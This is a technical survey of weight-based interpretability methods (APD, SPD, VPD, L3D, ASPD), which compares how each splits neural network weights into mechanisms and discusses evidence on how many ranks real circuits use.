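Removing subcomponents by random amounts catches errors that a simpler test would miss. Suppose an output is 3, and two subcomponents contribute +2 and −2 to it. Removing both leaves the output at 3, so they would pass a test that removed all the supposedly unused subcomponents together. A random draw usually removes more of one than of the other, which changes the output, so SPD has to count both as important.

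### Recovering the columns of the toy model

APD and SPD can be scored on the toy model of superposition because the correct pieces are the columns of its matrix $W$. For each column, the researchers found the learned component whose matching column was closest to it in direction. They averaged two measures across the columns: the cosine of the angle between the pair (1 means the same direction) and the ratio of their lengths. The SPD paper also reports these scores for the harder version with an extra identity matrix.

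| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | not recovered | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | not recovered | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD finds the directions but makes the components 7% to 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect this comes from a trade-off between the Schatten penalty and reproducing the output. SPD has no penalty on singular values, and its lengths are nearly right. L3D has no comparable length score because it rescales every direction to length one.

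These scores are based only on the best match for each column, so they wouldn't detect surplus pieces. This didn't matter in the SPD run that Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate for the pentagon network, where the 15 surplus subcomponents, out of 20 available, ended up with negligible size.

### One mechanism of rank three

The methods differ most on mechanisms with rank above one. Suppose a 256-by-256 weight matrix contains a mechanism that copies dates. It reads three perpendicular patterns, for the day, month and year, and writes three others, with singular values of 4, 2 and 1.

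| Method | Form of the mechanism | Numbers to store | What sets the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3D | one direction in Tucker form | 13,425 | a limit of 25, fixed in advance |
| APD | one full matrix | 65,536 | the penalty, during training |
| SPD or VPD | three outer products | 1,536 | the number of pieces grouped together |

L3D's direction can hold the three patterns and 22 others, and its loss does not remove the others if they are harmless. With a limit of two patterns, the direction would leave out the year and have an error of 22%.

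APD would keep the year only if dropping it harmed the output by more than the 1 it would remove from the total penalty of 4.41. APD learns the rank together with the grouping, which here means whether the date is one component or three. If texts always use all three parts together, the penalty is the same either way, but a single component takes up only one of the top-$k$ places. If many texts mention only a year, a separate component for the year reduces the penalty on those texts from 4.41 to 1.

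SPD needs at least three subcomponents. When the three parts always occur together, it has no reason to prefer one way of dividing them over another. The 2-by-2 identity matrix has the same ambiguity:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

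A subcomponent might thus blend the day with the month. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, say that the individual pieces of such a mechanism are meaningless and only their sum is meaningful. The columns of a Tucker factor matrix have the same problem. If some texts use only the year, however, the importance penalty favors a separate piece for the year, and that piece is meaningful.

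### Worst-case ablation

Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination of removals. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents have importance 0 on some input, and removing any one of them shifts an output by 0.01, up for half of them and down for the rest. If the shifts add up, random masks typically change the output by about 0.09, because most of the shifts cancel. Removing only the 500 subcomponents whose removal raises the output changes it by 5.

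VPD (Bushnaq et al., 2026) searches for such combinations during training. It uses gradient ascent to find the masks that change the output most, within the range the importances allow, and trains on those masks as well as random ones.

In VPD, one larger network predicts the importances of all the subcomponents. This importance network might do some of the computing itself by choosing which subcomponents to switch on. A reply in the discussion of Apollo Research's announcement of APD argues that a strict test of inactivity should prevent this. The output must also stay the same when the inactive subcomponents are partly or fully on, so it can't depend on their being switched off.

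VPD also changes the definition of simplicity, because a rank-one piece can still do several jobs. If eight circuits read the same pattern and write different ones, their sum is a single outer product. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions: a subcomponent would take part in two unrelated computations, one when its input pattern was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. VPD therefore adds a penalty proportional to

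$$\sum_c F_c\log_2(1+F_c),$$

where $F_c$ is roughly the number of tokens in a batch on which subcomponent $c$ is important. One piece that matters on eight tokens costs $8\log_2 9\approx25$. Eight pieces that matter on one token each cost 8 in total, so splitting pays.

Finally, VPD keeps track of whatever the subcomponents fail to cover:

$$\Delta = W-\sum_c u_cv_c^\top .$$

With $\Delta$ included, the pieces add up exactly to the weights. VPD treats $\Delta$ as unimportant on every input, so it may be removed at any time, and a small extra loss keeps it small.

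### A language model in rank-one pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers but not the embedding. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end, including 3,709 in the first layer and only 848 in the second. Each token needed 205 on average.

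Storing all 38,912 subcomponents takes between 60 and 150 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the wider MLP matrices. That is a few times as many as the weights, and thousands of times fewer than the APD components would need.

The 24 matrices could have a combined rank of up to 18,432. If they have full rank, 9,972 outer products can't add up to them, so the rest of the weights must be in $\Delta$ or in subcomponents that almost never matter.

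Bushnaq and colleagues judged the decomposition by comparing the prediction loss of several versions of the model. They also found the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
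| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Even the last version has a loss close to the original's, but the final column shows that running only the pieces VPD marks as important on each token gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. For comparison, the paper cites a large sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and scored 10% on the same measure.

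Worst-case ablation remains a weakness. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust at 20 steps and not at all robust at 160, but they argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer using a large dictionary of rarely active features. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on matched objectives, although VPD was more robust to being tested on an objective it hadn't been trained for.

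Researchers can also edit the pieces, which is stronger evidence that they are real. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":(". The researchers changed its output to the model's vector for the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as shocked faces. The side effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, though fine-tuning performed better overall.

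The pieces are only partly reproducible. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when VPD decomposed this model from two random starts, the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for output patterns and 0.51 for input patterns. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since there are many ways to divide a higher-rank mechanism into pieces. Some probably arose because the runs hadn't fully converged.

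### Grouping the pieces

A mechanism may have a rank above one or span several matrices, so SPD and VPD need a way to group subcomponents. When Apollo Research announced APD, it proposed finding rank-one pieces first and then grouping them to make the description of what the network does on each input as short as possible. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the pieces by eye, which was easy because they knew the mechanisms of their toy models. VPD uses an algorithm that merges subcomponents into larger and larger groups, with some randomness, and uses description length to decide which groups to form.

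A simple version of the calculation shows why description length is a sensible guide. To describe one input, one names each component in use, which takes $\log_2 C$ bits if there are $C$ to choose from, and then gives $\alpha$ bits of detail for each of its ranks. When a text uses the day, month and year together, the descriptions take

$$3(\log_2 C+\alpha)\ \text{bits if separate},\qquad \log_2 C+3\alpha\ \text{bits if grouped}.$$

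Grouping saves $2\log_2 C$ bits when a text uses the whole date, because only one component has to be named instead of three. But when a text uses only the year, grouping wastes $2\alpha$ bits on the day and month. With 10,000 components, a name takes 13.3 bits. If $\alpha$ is 8 and every text that uses a date uses either one part or all three, grouping saves bits on average when more than about 38% of those texts use all three.

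A higher $\alpha$ gives smaller groups. VPD thus replaces L3D's rank limit with another setting, but this one is applied after training and takes much less compute to vary.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clustering in their own analyses because they found most subcomponents interpretable without it. But an interpretable subcomponent can still be part of a larger mechanism. For example, a subcomponent that copies only the year would be easy to label, but its examples would not show that it belongs to a mechanism for dates.

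### Decomposing only the chosen inputs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and much of the result may be irrelevant to the behaviour under study. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey presented a targeted version that explains the network only on a chosen set of inputs. It puts everything else into the catch-all $\Delta$, which can have any rank.

Targeted decomposition alternates between two streams of data, the chosen inputs and general text. Running SPD or VPD on the chosen inputs alone would not work, because inputs of one kind produce activations in only a few directions, leaving the subcomponents unconstrained in the others. On the chosen inputs, the method removes $\Delta$ in the most harmful way it can find, which forces the subcomponents to perform the computation. On general text, $\Delta$ stays fully on. The importance penalty applies to both streams, which encourages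 subcomponents that are inactive on general text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey used it to extract everything the four-layer model above needs for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only those subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. It broke down on every other language they tried, with divergences of 2 or more, and on English it mostly predicted "the".

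They also applied the method to a larger model with 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding weights, about the size of GPT-2 small. The chosen inputs were only two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents. Removing the ones specific to these completions stopped the model from producing them and left it almost unchanged on other text. Swapping the output patterns of two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The training doesn't reward subcomponents for still working after a swap, so this is good evidence that they do what they appear to do.

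However, the targeted pieces are not simply a subset of the full decomposition. For the same two lines in the four-layer model, targeted decomposition found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition used 1,708. When two pieces of one matrix are always active in the same proportions on the chosen inputs, a single outer product can replace both. Choosing too narrow a set of inputs therefore merges mechanisms that broader data would separate.

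Redundancy is another difficulty. If a model stores a fact twice, the decomposition can reproduce the output with one copy and leave the other in $\Delta$. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model built to have duplicates and found preliminary signs of it in the CSS decomposition. Someone using the decomposition to delete the fact would miss the second copy.

### Tying pieces to activations

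*Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) reaches much larger models by giving up most of VPD's requirements. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), pairs every rank-one piece with a feature of the activations. An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder reads the activations and switches on an average of 32 features per token. Each feature switches on its own piece, so the rebuilt output of the weight matrix is

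$$\hat y=\sum_{c\ \text{on}}u_c\,(v_c^\top x).$$

ASPD trains the pieces to match the matrix's output, $Wx$, and trains the features to rebuild the activations. The training signal comes from the matrix itself, whereas in VPD it has to travel back through all the later layers. ASPD doesn't test what happens when unused pieces are partly on, and its pieces don't have to add up to $W$.

The paper compares ASPD with VPD on one matrix in each of three models, using three tests. In the first, a language model sees five snippets of text, four of which activate a piece, and must pick out the one that doesn't; guessing gives a score of 0.20. The second measures how much the tokens that activate different pieces overlap. The third removes the pieces that most affect a chosen feature in a separately trained sparse autoencoder and measures what share of the resulting change falls on that feature. The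 table gives this share relative to the share for randomly chosen pieces.

| Matrix | Odd one out: ASPD, VPD | Overlap: ASPD, VPD | Targeted edit: ASPD, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input, layer 0 | 0.68, 0.37 | 0.01, 0.01 | 3.1, 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output, layer 13 | 0.62, 0.20 | 0.03, 0.44 | 2.7, 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output, layer 17 | 0.57, 0.22 | 0.03, 0.18 | 6.7, 0.9 |

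On the two larger models, VPD's pieces score no better than chance on interpretability and work no better than random pieces for editing. An overlap of 0.44 suggests that VPD didn't find distinct pieces in the Gemma matrix. VPD's score on GPT-2 rises from 0.37 to 0.53 if one ignores tokens on which a piece has an importance of 0.1 or less, but its scores on the other two models stay close to chance.

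The link to activation features may not explain the difference. The paper also tested a transcoder recast as a set of rank-one pieces. The transcoder has no separate loss for rebuilding activations, and it scored 0.60 on the Qwen matrix, about the same as ASPD, but only 0.29 on the Gemma matrix. Adding the local training signal to VPD helped only a little.

The editing scores also look better as ratios than as absolute shares. Edits based on ASPD put 5.3% of the total change on the intended feature in Qwen-3-8B and 1.3% in Gemma-2-2B, with the rest falling on other features. None of the three tests measures whether unused pieces can be removed in any combination, which is the property VPD trains for.

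"Up to Qwen-3-8B" therefore refers to one matrix of that model. The largest ASPD decomposition covers all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 442,368 pieces. The researchers used this decomposition to trace a well-known circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found pieces for several of its known steps. Removing one pair of pieces from an attention head largely suppressed the attention pattern the circuit relies on.

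### Must the pieces add up to the weights?

APD, SPD and VPD all assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, has questioned this assumption with a small example. A layer multiplies its two-dimensional input by 5, and the input holds three features in superposition, whose directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are 120 degrees apart. It seems natural to give each feature its own rank-one piece, $5v_iv_i^\top$, which turns $v_i$ into $5v_i$ as the layer does. But

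$$5v_1v_1^\top+5v_2v_2^\top+5v_3v_3^\top=\begin{pmatrix}7.5&0\\0&7.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{while}\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Shrinking each piece by a third corrects the sum, but then the first piece turns $v_1$ into only $3.3v_1$, and the rest has to come from the other two. No other choice of pieces works. If the first piece can be removed whenever only feature 2 or feature 3 is present, it must turn both $v_2$ and $v_3$ into zero. Those two directions span the whole plane, so the piece must be zero.

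APD would describe the matrix as a single component of rank two. Heimersheim agrees with that description because the layer treats all three features alike, so he doesn't regard this case as a failure of APD. Bushnaq adds that with a hundred million features in the plane, one piece per feature would take far more information to write down than the four numbers in the matrix.

Heimersheim is mainly concerned about neurons that serve several mechanisms at once. In the toy model of superposition, each weight belongs to one feature, so adding up the pieces is trivial. In a realistic network, many inputs feed the same ReLU neuron, and its response to one depends on the others. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ responds to any $x_1$ above 0.2 when $x_2=0.8$. Without the weight on $x_2$, it responds only when $x_1$ exceeds 1. If the two weights belong to different mechanisms,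 removing either mechanism changes how the other works.

The main reply comes from the theory of circuits in superposition, whose constructions build each weight matrix as a sum over circuits. The discussion under Apollo Research's announcement adds that activations can hold more features than dimensions, but a network can't hold more independent mechanisms than it has weights. On this view, requiring the components to sum to the weights restricts the method little and keeps it from producing structure that isn't in the network, such as the ever finer pieces that a transcoder finds as its dictionary grows. Heimersheim accepts that the theory suggests this, but notes that no trained network is known to work like its constructions.

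He also describes a weaker requirement, which he credits to Bushnaq. For a network with mechanisms A, B and C, there should be some setting of the weights that removes A alone, another that removes A and B, and so on for every combination. Those settings needn't be simple subtractions. The requirement would rule out a separate piece for each feature in the example but still allow neurons whose mechanisms depend on each other. No published method seems to train for it directly.

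The experimental evidence is inconclusive. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports that requiring the transcoder's pieces to add up to the weights lowered its odd-one-out score from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen-3-8B and from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2. Dropping the requirement from a version of VPD made little difference. The scores measure how easy the pieces are to label, and a method could score well by splitting a single linear operation into thousands of easily labeled parts.

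L3D doesn't require its directions to sum to the weights. In Heimersheim's example, it could learn the three directions $v_iv_i^\top$, one for each feature, and its loss wouldn't penalize them for adding up to more than the weights. The result would be three circuits for a layer that only multiplies its input by 5.

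## How many ranks real mechanisms use

L3D's test with grouped features left open whether any circuit needs a rank above one. Other work has clear examples of mechanisms that need only one rank and of mechanisms that need more. One rank in each matrix can be enough for a mechanism that responds to a single feature or selects which earlier word an attention head attends to. A mechanism that passes on everything a layer holds needs as many ranks as the layer has dimensions. In trained language models, the number of ranks found also depends on the method and on the inputs that researchers choose.

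### One toy network with both kinds

The pentagon network with an extra identity matrix computes

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,W x + b).$$

As in the plain pentagon network, SPD returns one rank-one piece for each column of $W$. The matrix $I$ has rank two and matters on almost every input. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed SPD more than two pieces for $I$, but it used exactly two, and the others were negligibly small. In the larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, it used ten pieces for $I$.

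This count depends on the rule that the pieces must add up to the weights. L3D has no such rule and, as in Heimersheim's example, would probably find five rank-one mechanisms here, one for each feature.

The researchers put the identity matrix there themselves, so the test shows what SPD does with a full-rank mechanism, but not how often training produces one.

### An output matrix that APD and SPD read differently

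The compressed-computation model of Braun and colleagues is a better test, because its weights come from training. It has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, each with its own random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The matrix $W_{in}$ maps the stream to the neurons, and $W_{out}$ writes their activations back to the stream. For every input $x_i$, the network has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

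APD and SPD both split $W_{in}$ into 100 pieces, one for each input. APD also split $W_{out}$ into about 100 pieces. SPD found only 50 in $W_{out}$, and a single active input made many of them important, so Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted them as one mechanism of rank 50. A matrix fed by 50 neurons can't have a higher rank, so in effect SPD found no way to divide $W_{out}$. When the neurons were spread over two or three layers, SPD again found a single output mechanism, spanning all the layers, though these results varied with the random seed.

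Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure which answer to expect. They now believe that SPD's answer is right and that APD's is wrong because top-k was badly chosen. They don't explain how, but it might happen as follows. Suppose $k$ allows an average of one component for each active input. If $W_{out}$ really is a single mechanism, an input with one active feature needs two components, that feature's piece of $W_{in}$ and the whole of $W_{out}$, but there is room for only one. APD can fit both into one component by combining the piece of $W_{in}$ for input $i$ with just enough of $W_{out}$ to produce that input's output. If the neurons have no biases, input $i$ at any positive strength produces activations along a single line, $a_i$, so a rank-one share of $W_{out}$ is enough.

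APD's penalty on singular values also favors splitting $W_{out}$. An undivided $W_{out}$ is used on every input and adds 50 terms to the penalty each time, while a rank-one piece adds one. A better choice of $k$ might therefore not have been enough to keep $W_{out}$ whole.

The bundled answer can't be exact, however. To reproduce the output for input $i$ alone, a rank-one share must have the form $W_{out}\,a_iq_i^\top$ with $q_i\cdot a_i = 1$. If the 100 shares add up to $W_{out}$, which has rank 50, then

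$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} a_iq_i^\top = I_{50}.$$

The diagonal entries sum to 100 on the left and 50 on the right. So on average a share can supply only half of its own input's output, and the rest has to come from other inputs' shares. This fits Bushnaq and colleagues' criticism that APD's components are too small and that some of them partly represent a second input.

$W_{in}$ doesn't have this problem because 100 directions can easily be linearly independent in 1,000 dimensions. In general, a matrix splits exactly by feature on its input side only if the features' directions are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. Even then, a nonlinearity after the matrix can make the split work. The decoding matrix of the pentagon network receives five features in two dimensions, but each of its rows feeds a separate ReLU. When only one feature is present,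 the other four ReLUs output zero, so removing their rows doesn't change the output.

SPD also split $W_{out}$ into roughly one piece per input when Bushnaq and colleagues set the weight on its importance penalty too high. The importances then fell far below 1 and the reconstruction losses rose, so the problem was at least detectable. L3D would also be pushed toward splitting this matrix, because its one-tenth rule would limit any direction to rank 5 there.

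### Whether the 100 circuits exist

All of this assumes that the network contains 100 circuits to find. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) gives reasons to doubt it. The 100 random directions in the residual stream are not quite perpendicular. Let $G$ be the matrix of their dot products. The stream then contributes $Gx$ to the output instead of $x$, and the neurons have to supply

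$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + (I-G)\,x.$$

The entries of $I-G$ are small, typically about 0.03, but there are nearly 10,000 of them. The network's low loss depends on this mixing. The mixing term also determines a 50-dimensional subspace in which the neurons' directions concentrate.

If the neurons mostly correct for mixing, which involves all the inputs together, an undivided $W_{out}$ makes sense. But SPD's split of $W_{in}$ then shows only that the inputs arrive along separate directions, and the network may not compute 100 separate functions.

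Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, ran the fourth-power experiment mentioned earlier, in which each function uses five to seven neurons. The fourth power isn't critical, because the network learned all 100 functions about equally well with every power they tried from 2.5 to 8.

The solution is simple enough to describe almost completely. An input's weight to a neuron is either about 0.34 or about −0.02, so each input has a code, which is the set of neurons it switches on. In every test, moving one input's activations onto another input's code neurons made the network output the second input. The output matrix is very nearly a scaled version (cosine similarity 0.996) of the input matrix's pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the input matrix. A network rebuilt from the codes and three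 numbers has a loss only 13% higher than the original's.

This trained network does seem to contain 100 overlapping circuits, each of rank one in its input matrix. At the output, 100 activation patterns still share 50 neurons and no nonlinearity follows, so the counting argument applies again. SPD might well return the output matrix as one block of rank 50 even for this network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on it.

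*Compressed Computation* studies the pair-checking task from the theory and finds no separate circuits. Its network has 100 inputs, three of them present at a time. With 1,000 neurons, the network learned to connect every neuron to every input with a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25, in no visible pattern. For any given pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to their two weights. If we ignore the other inputs and take a bias of 0.05, the groups' activations are as follows.

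| Inputs present | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by four gives 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The third input adds noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. The network used this dense design even when it had enough neurons to give every pair of inputs its own. According to the paper's approximate analysis, dense circuits are less noisy than the sparse designs from the theory as long as few inputs are present at once. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also favours dense circuits.

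The circuit for one pair in this network uses all 1,000 neurons but has low rank. It has two inputs and one output, so it needs rank two in the first matrix and rank one in the second. It still can't be removed without damaging other circuits, because each input's column in the first matrix is shared by 99 pairs. A decomposition might therefore find 100 input pieces in that matrix, but not 4,950 separate pair circuits.

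### Singular directions inside attention heads

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) gives the most direct measurements of how many ranks mechanisms use in trained language models. An attention head has a query-key matrix, which determines which positions it attends to, and an output-value matrix, which determines what it copies. With biases included, these have ranks of 64 and 65 in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues took the SVD of both matrices in every head, and of the MLP matrices, then trained a mask value between 0 and 1 for each singular direction. One loss term kept the model's output close to the original, and another pushed the mask values towards zero.

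They did this for three standard tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model completes sentences like "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to". In the second task, it has to choose a pronoun that fits a name, and in the third, it has to continue with a number greater than one given earlier.

| Task | Directions turned off | KL divergence | Accuracy, before and after | Exact match |
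|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.86 |

An average query-key matrix would keep about six of its 64 directions for the indirect-object task. Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the reduced model gives the same answer as the original. The greater-than result is poor by that measure, although Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect on performance as minimal. Many numbers are acceptable answers in the greater-than task, so the top choice may change even when the probabilities change only slightly.

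The percentages make the mechanisms look smaller than they are. Outside the query-key matrices, a direction that is "off" still receives activations from a similar prompt with a different answer, so it can still supply whatever the two prompts have in common. The prompts are also very uniform. By the earlier projection argument, a low-rank matrix can replace any matrix whose inputs span few directions, so a head that copies names might need many more directions for ordinary text than for these sentences. If the percentages pool all the matrices, 8.7% of the model's roughly 37,000 directions is still about 3,200 directions for one narrow task.

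The directions within a single head are more informative. Head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) is a well-known part of the indirect-object circuit. Its largest singular direction responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of any text as to later tokens. The seventh separates people from actions. In the example sentence, "Mary" scores +2.78 and "went" scores −4.33. The 28th responds to names, and more strongly to a name's first mention than to later ones. So one rank-64 head seems to do several rank-one jobs. Truncating the matrix can remove some of them, since keeping only the 25 largest singular values would delete the 28th direction.

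The pronoun task gave the best causal evidence. Ahmad and colleagues found directions in the model's output that favour "he" or "she", and they could flip the predicted pronoun every time by changing a direction's strength.

SVD can miss a network's features altogether, as it does in the pentagon network. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that fixed singular directions may limit their method, and they tested only GPT-2 small.

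### Where attention looks and what it copies

VPD learns its rank-one pieces instead of taking them from SVD, and its pieces can cover all the heads in a layer. Bushnaq and colleagues examined attention layer 1 of the four-layer language model described earlier. Each of the layer's four matrices could have rank as high as 768, but VPD used far fewer pieces.

| Matrix | Role | Pieces in use |
|---|---|---|
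| Query | what the current token looks for | 15 |
| Key | what earlier tokens offer | 48 |
| Value | what the layer copies from them | 226 |
| Output | what it writes to the residual stream | 97 |

Attention to the previous token is a behaviour that practically every language model has. Here most of it comes from one query piece and one key piece. If $v_Q$ and $v_K$ are their input patterns, and $x_t$ and $x_{t'}$ are the activations at the current token and an earlier one, the pair adds

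$$(v_Q\cdot x_t)\,(v_K\cdot x_{t'})\;s_h(t-t')$$

to the attention score in head $h$. The last factor depends only on the head and the distance between the tokens. The query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, so distance presumably does most of the work. The factor is large at short distances and small or negative at long ones.

Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. This is good evidence that one rank in each matrix is enough to determine where a head attends. It also shows a drawback of studying heads one at a time, which would count this single mechanism several times.

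Previous-token attention needs only one rank to choose the token but probably a great many to carry its contents. The heads that look at the previous token mostly copy from different subspaces of the residual stream, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this lets the layer carry more information than one head could. The number of value pieces is further evidence that copying uses many ranks. If L3D gave such a circuit a single direction with the same rank limit in all four matrices, the limit would be far too high for the queries and might be too low for the values.

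The same query piece also works with another key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common linking words, to make heads attend to the most recent boundary in the text. At least 17 value pieces tend to be important along with that key piece. Two mechanisms therefore depend on the same rank-one piece of the query matrix.

A third, more selective behaviour uses one query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and matters mainly when "it" or "there" comes before them. This query piece works with two key pieces, one for "it" and one mostly for "there" and "here". Both key pieces respond to "it", so one could count either a single mechanism with rank two on the key side or two mechanisms of rank one. These pieces sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

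VPD's pieces have rank one by design, so evidence that a mechanism is low-rank has to come from how few pieces a behaviour needs. That number could depend on how many pieces VPD starts with, so Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with between half and four times the usual number. The total in use across the model stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

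### Bilinear layers and single neurons

MLP layers are harder to analyse than attention scores because of the nonlinearity in the middle. A bilinear layer avoids the problem. It multiplies its input by two weight matrices and then multiplies the two results together, entry by entry. If the rows of the matrices are $a_k$ and $b_k$, the layer's output in any direction $u$ is

$$\sum_k u_k\,(a_k\cdot x)(b_k\cdot x) = x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2,$$

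where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights, and $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The rank of $Q$ is the number of input patterns that affect this output. For example, a layer that computes the product of two inputs has

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2,$$

which is rank two.

In 2024, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues reported in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that trained bilinear layers have interpretable low-rank structure of this kind in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. The low rank applies to each output separately, so a layer with hundreds of outputs can still have full rank overall. Few large models use purely bilinear layers, but the finding comes from the weights alone, so a narrow set of prompts can't have made the rank look low.

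The neurons in an ordinary MLP layer already divide its input matrix into rank-one pieces. Neuron $k$'s incoming weights $w_k$ form row $k$ of the matrix. The piece for that neuron keeps this row and sets all others to zero, so it equals the outer product $e_kw_k^\top$, where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. These pieces add up exactly to the matrix and require no training.

Two reports from late 2026 support this division. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these claims hold up, many single-neuron pieces are good candidates for subcomponents, and any learned decomposition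 of an MLP layer should have to outperform them.

But they would still not show which neurons work together. A mechanism made of ten neurons that respond to ten different patterns has rank ten in the input matrix.

A neuron can serve many functions even if it rarely serves more than one at a time. In the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, each neuron serves about eleven functions, and each input is positive 1% of the time. At least one of a neuron's eleven or so inputs switches it on about 10% of the time, and only a twentieth of those cases involve two or more. Cammarata's claim would exclude a neuron like this, but Anthropic's, taken alone, would not.

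Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately also matters. If the neuron does one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, both behaviors depend on the same incoming weights, so moving the network along the corresponding rank-one direction changes both. This holds whether the direction comes from L3D, from SPD or from the neuron itself.

The claims are about neurons. In an attention layer, no nonlinearity acts on each entry of the query, key and value vectors to single out natural units. L3D's language-model test covered an attention block, so the claims neither support nor undermine that test's results.

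### Low rank by design

*Tucker Attention* (Klein, Kusch and colleagues, 2026) imposes low rank on a model before training. It multiplies each head's query and key matrices, stacks the products for all heads into a three-way array, and stores that array in Tucker form. It does the same with the value and output matrices. The heads form a separate mode of each array, unlike in L3D. With Tucker rank [8, 64, 64], the heads are combinations of eight patterns, and all the heads in a layer share 64 query patterns and 64 key patterns.

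They trained GPT-2 from scratch with 12 heads and a width of 768. These are the results with ordinary position embeddings.

| Attention | Size of attention weights | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.6 MB | 2.861 |
| Tucker [8, 128, 128] | 15.7 MB | 2.868 |
| Tucker [8, 128, 64] | 10.2 MB | 2.917 |
| Tucker [8, 64, 64] | 6.3 MB | 2.950 |

The first limit barely reduces performance, and the last reduces it modestly. In a larger model, Llama-3-1B, ranks of [32, 64, 64] cut the attention weights from 268 to 12.6 MB and raised perplexity from 12.9 to 14.8.

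These models show that training can find good solutions within a tight limit, but not what rank a mechanism would have without one. A model that can copy only 64 patterns per layer may learn to copy less, or to do more of the computation in its MLP layers. The limit also differs from L3D's because it applies to a whole layer rather than to each circuit.

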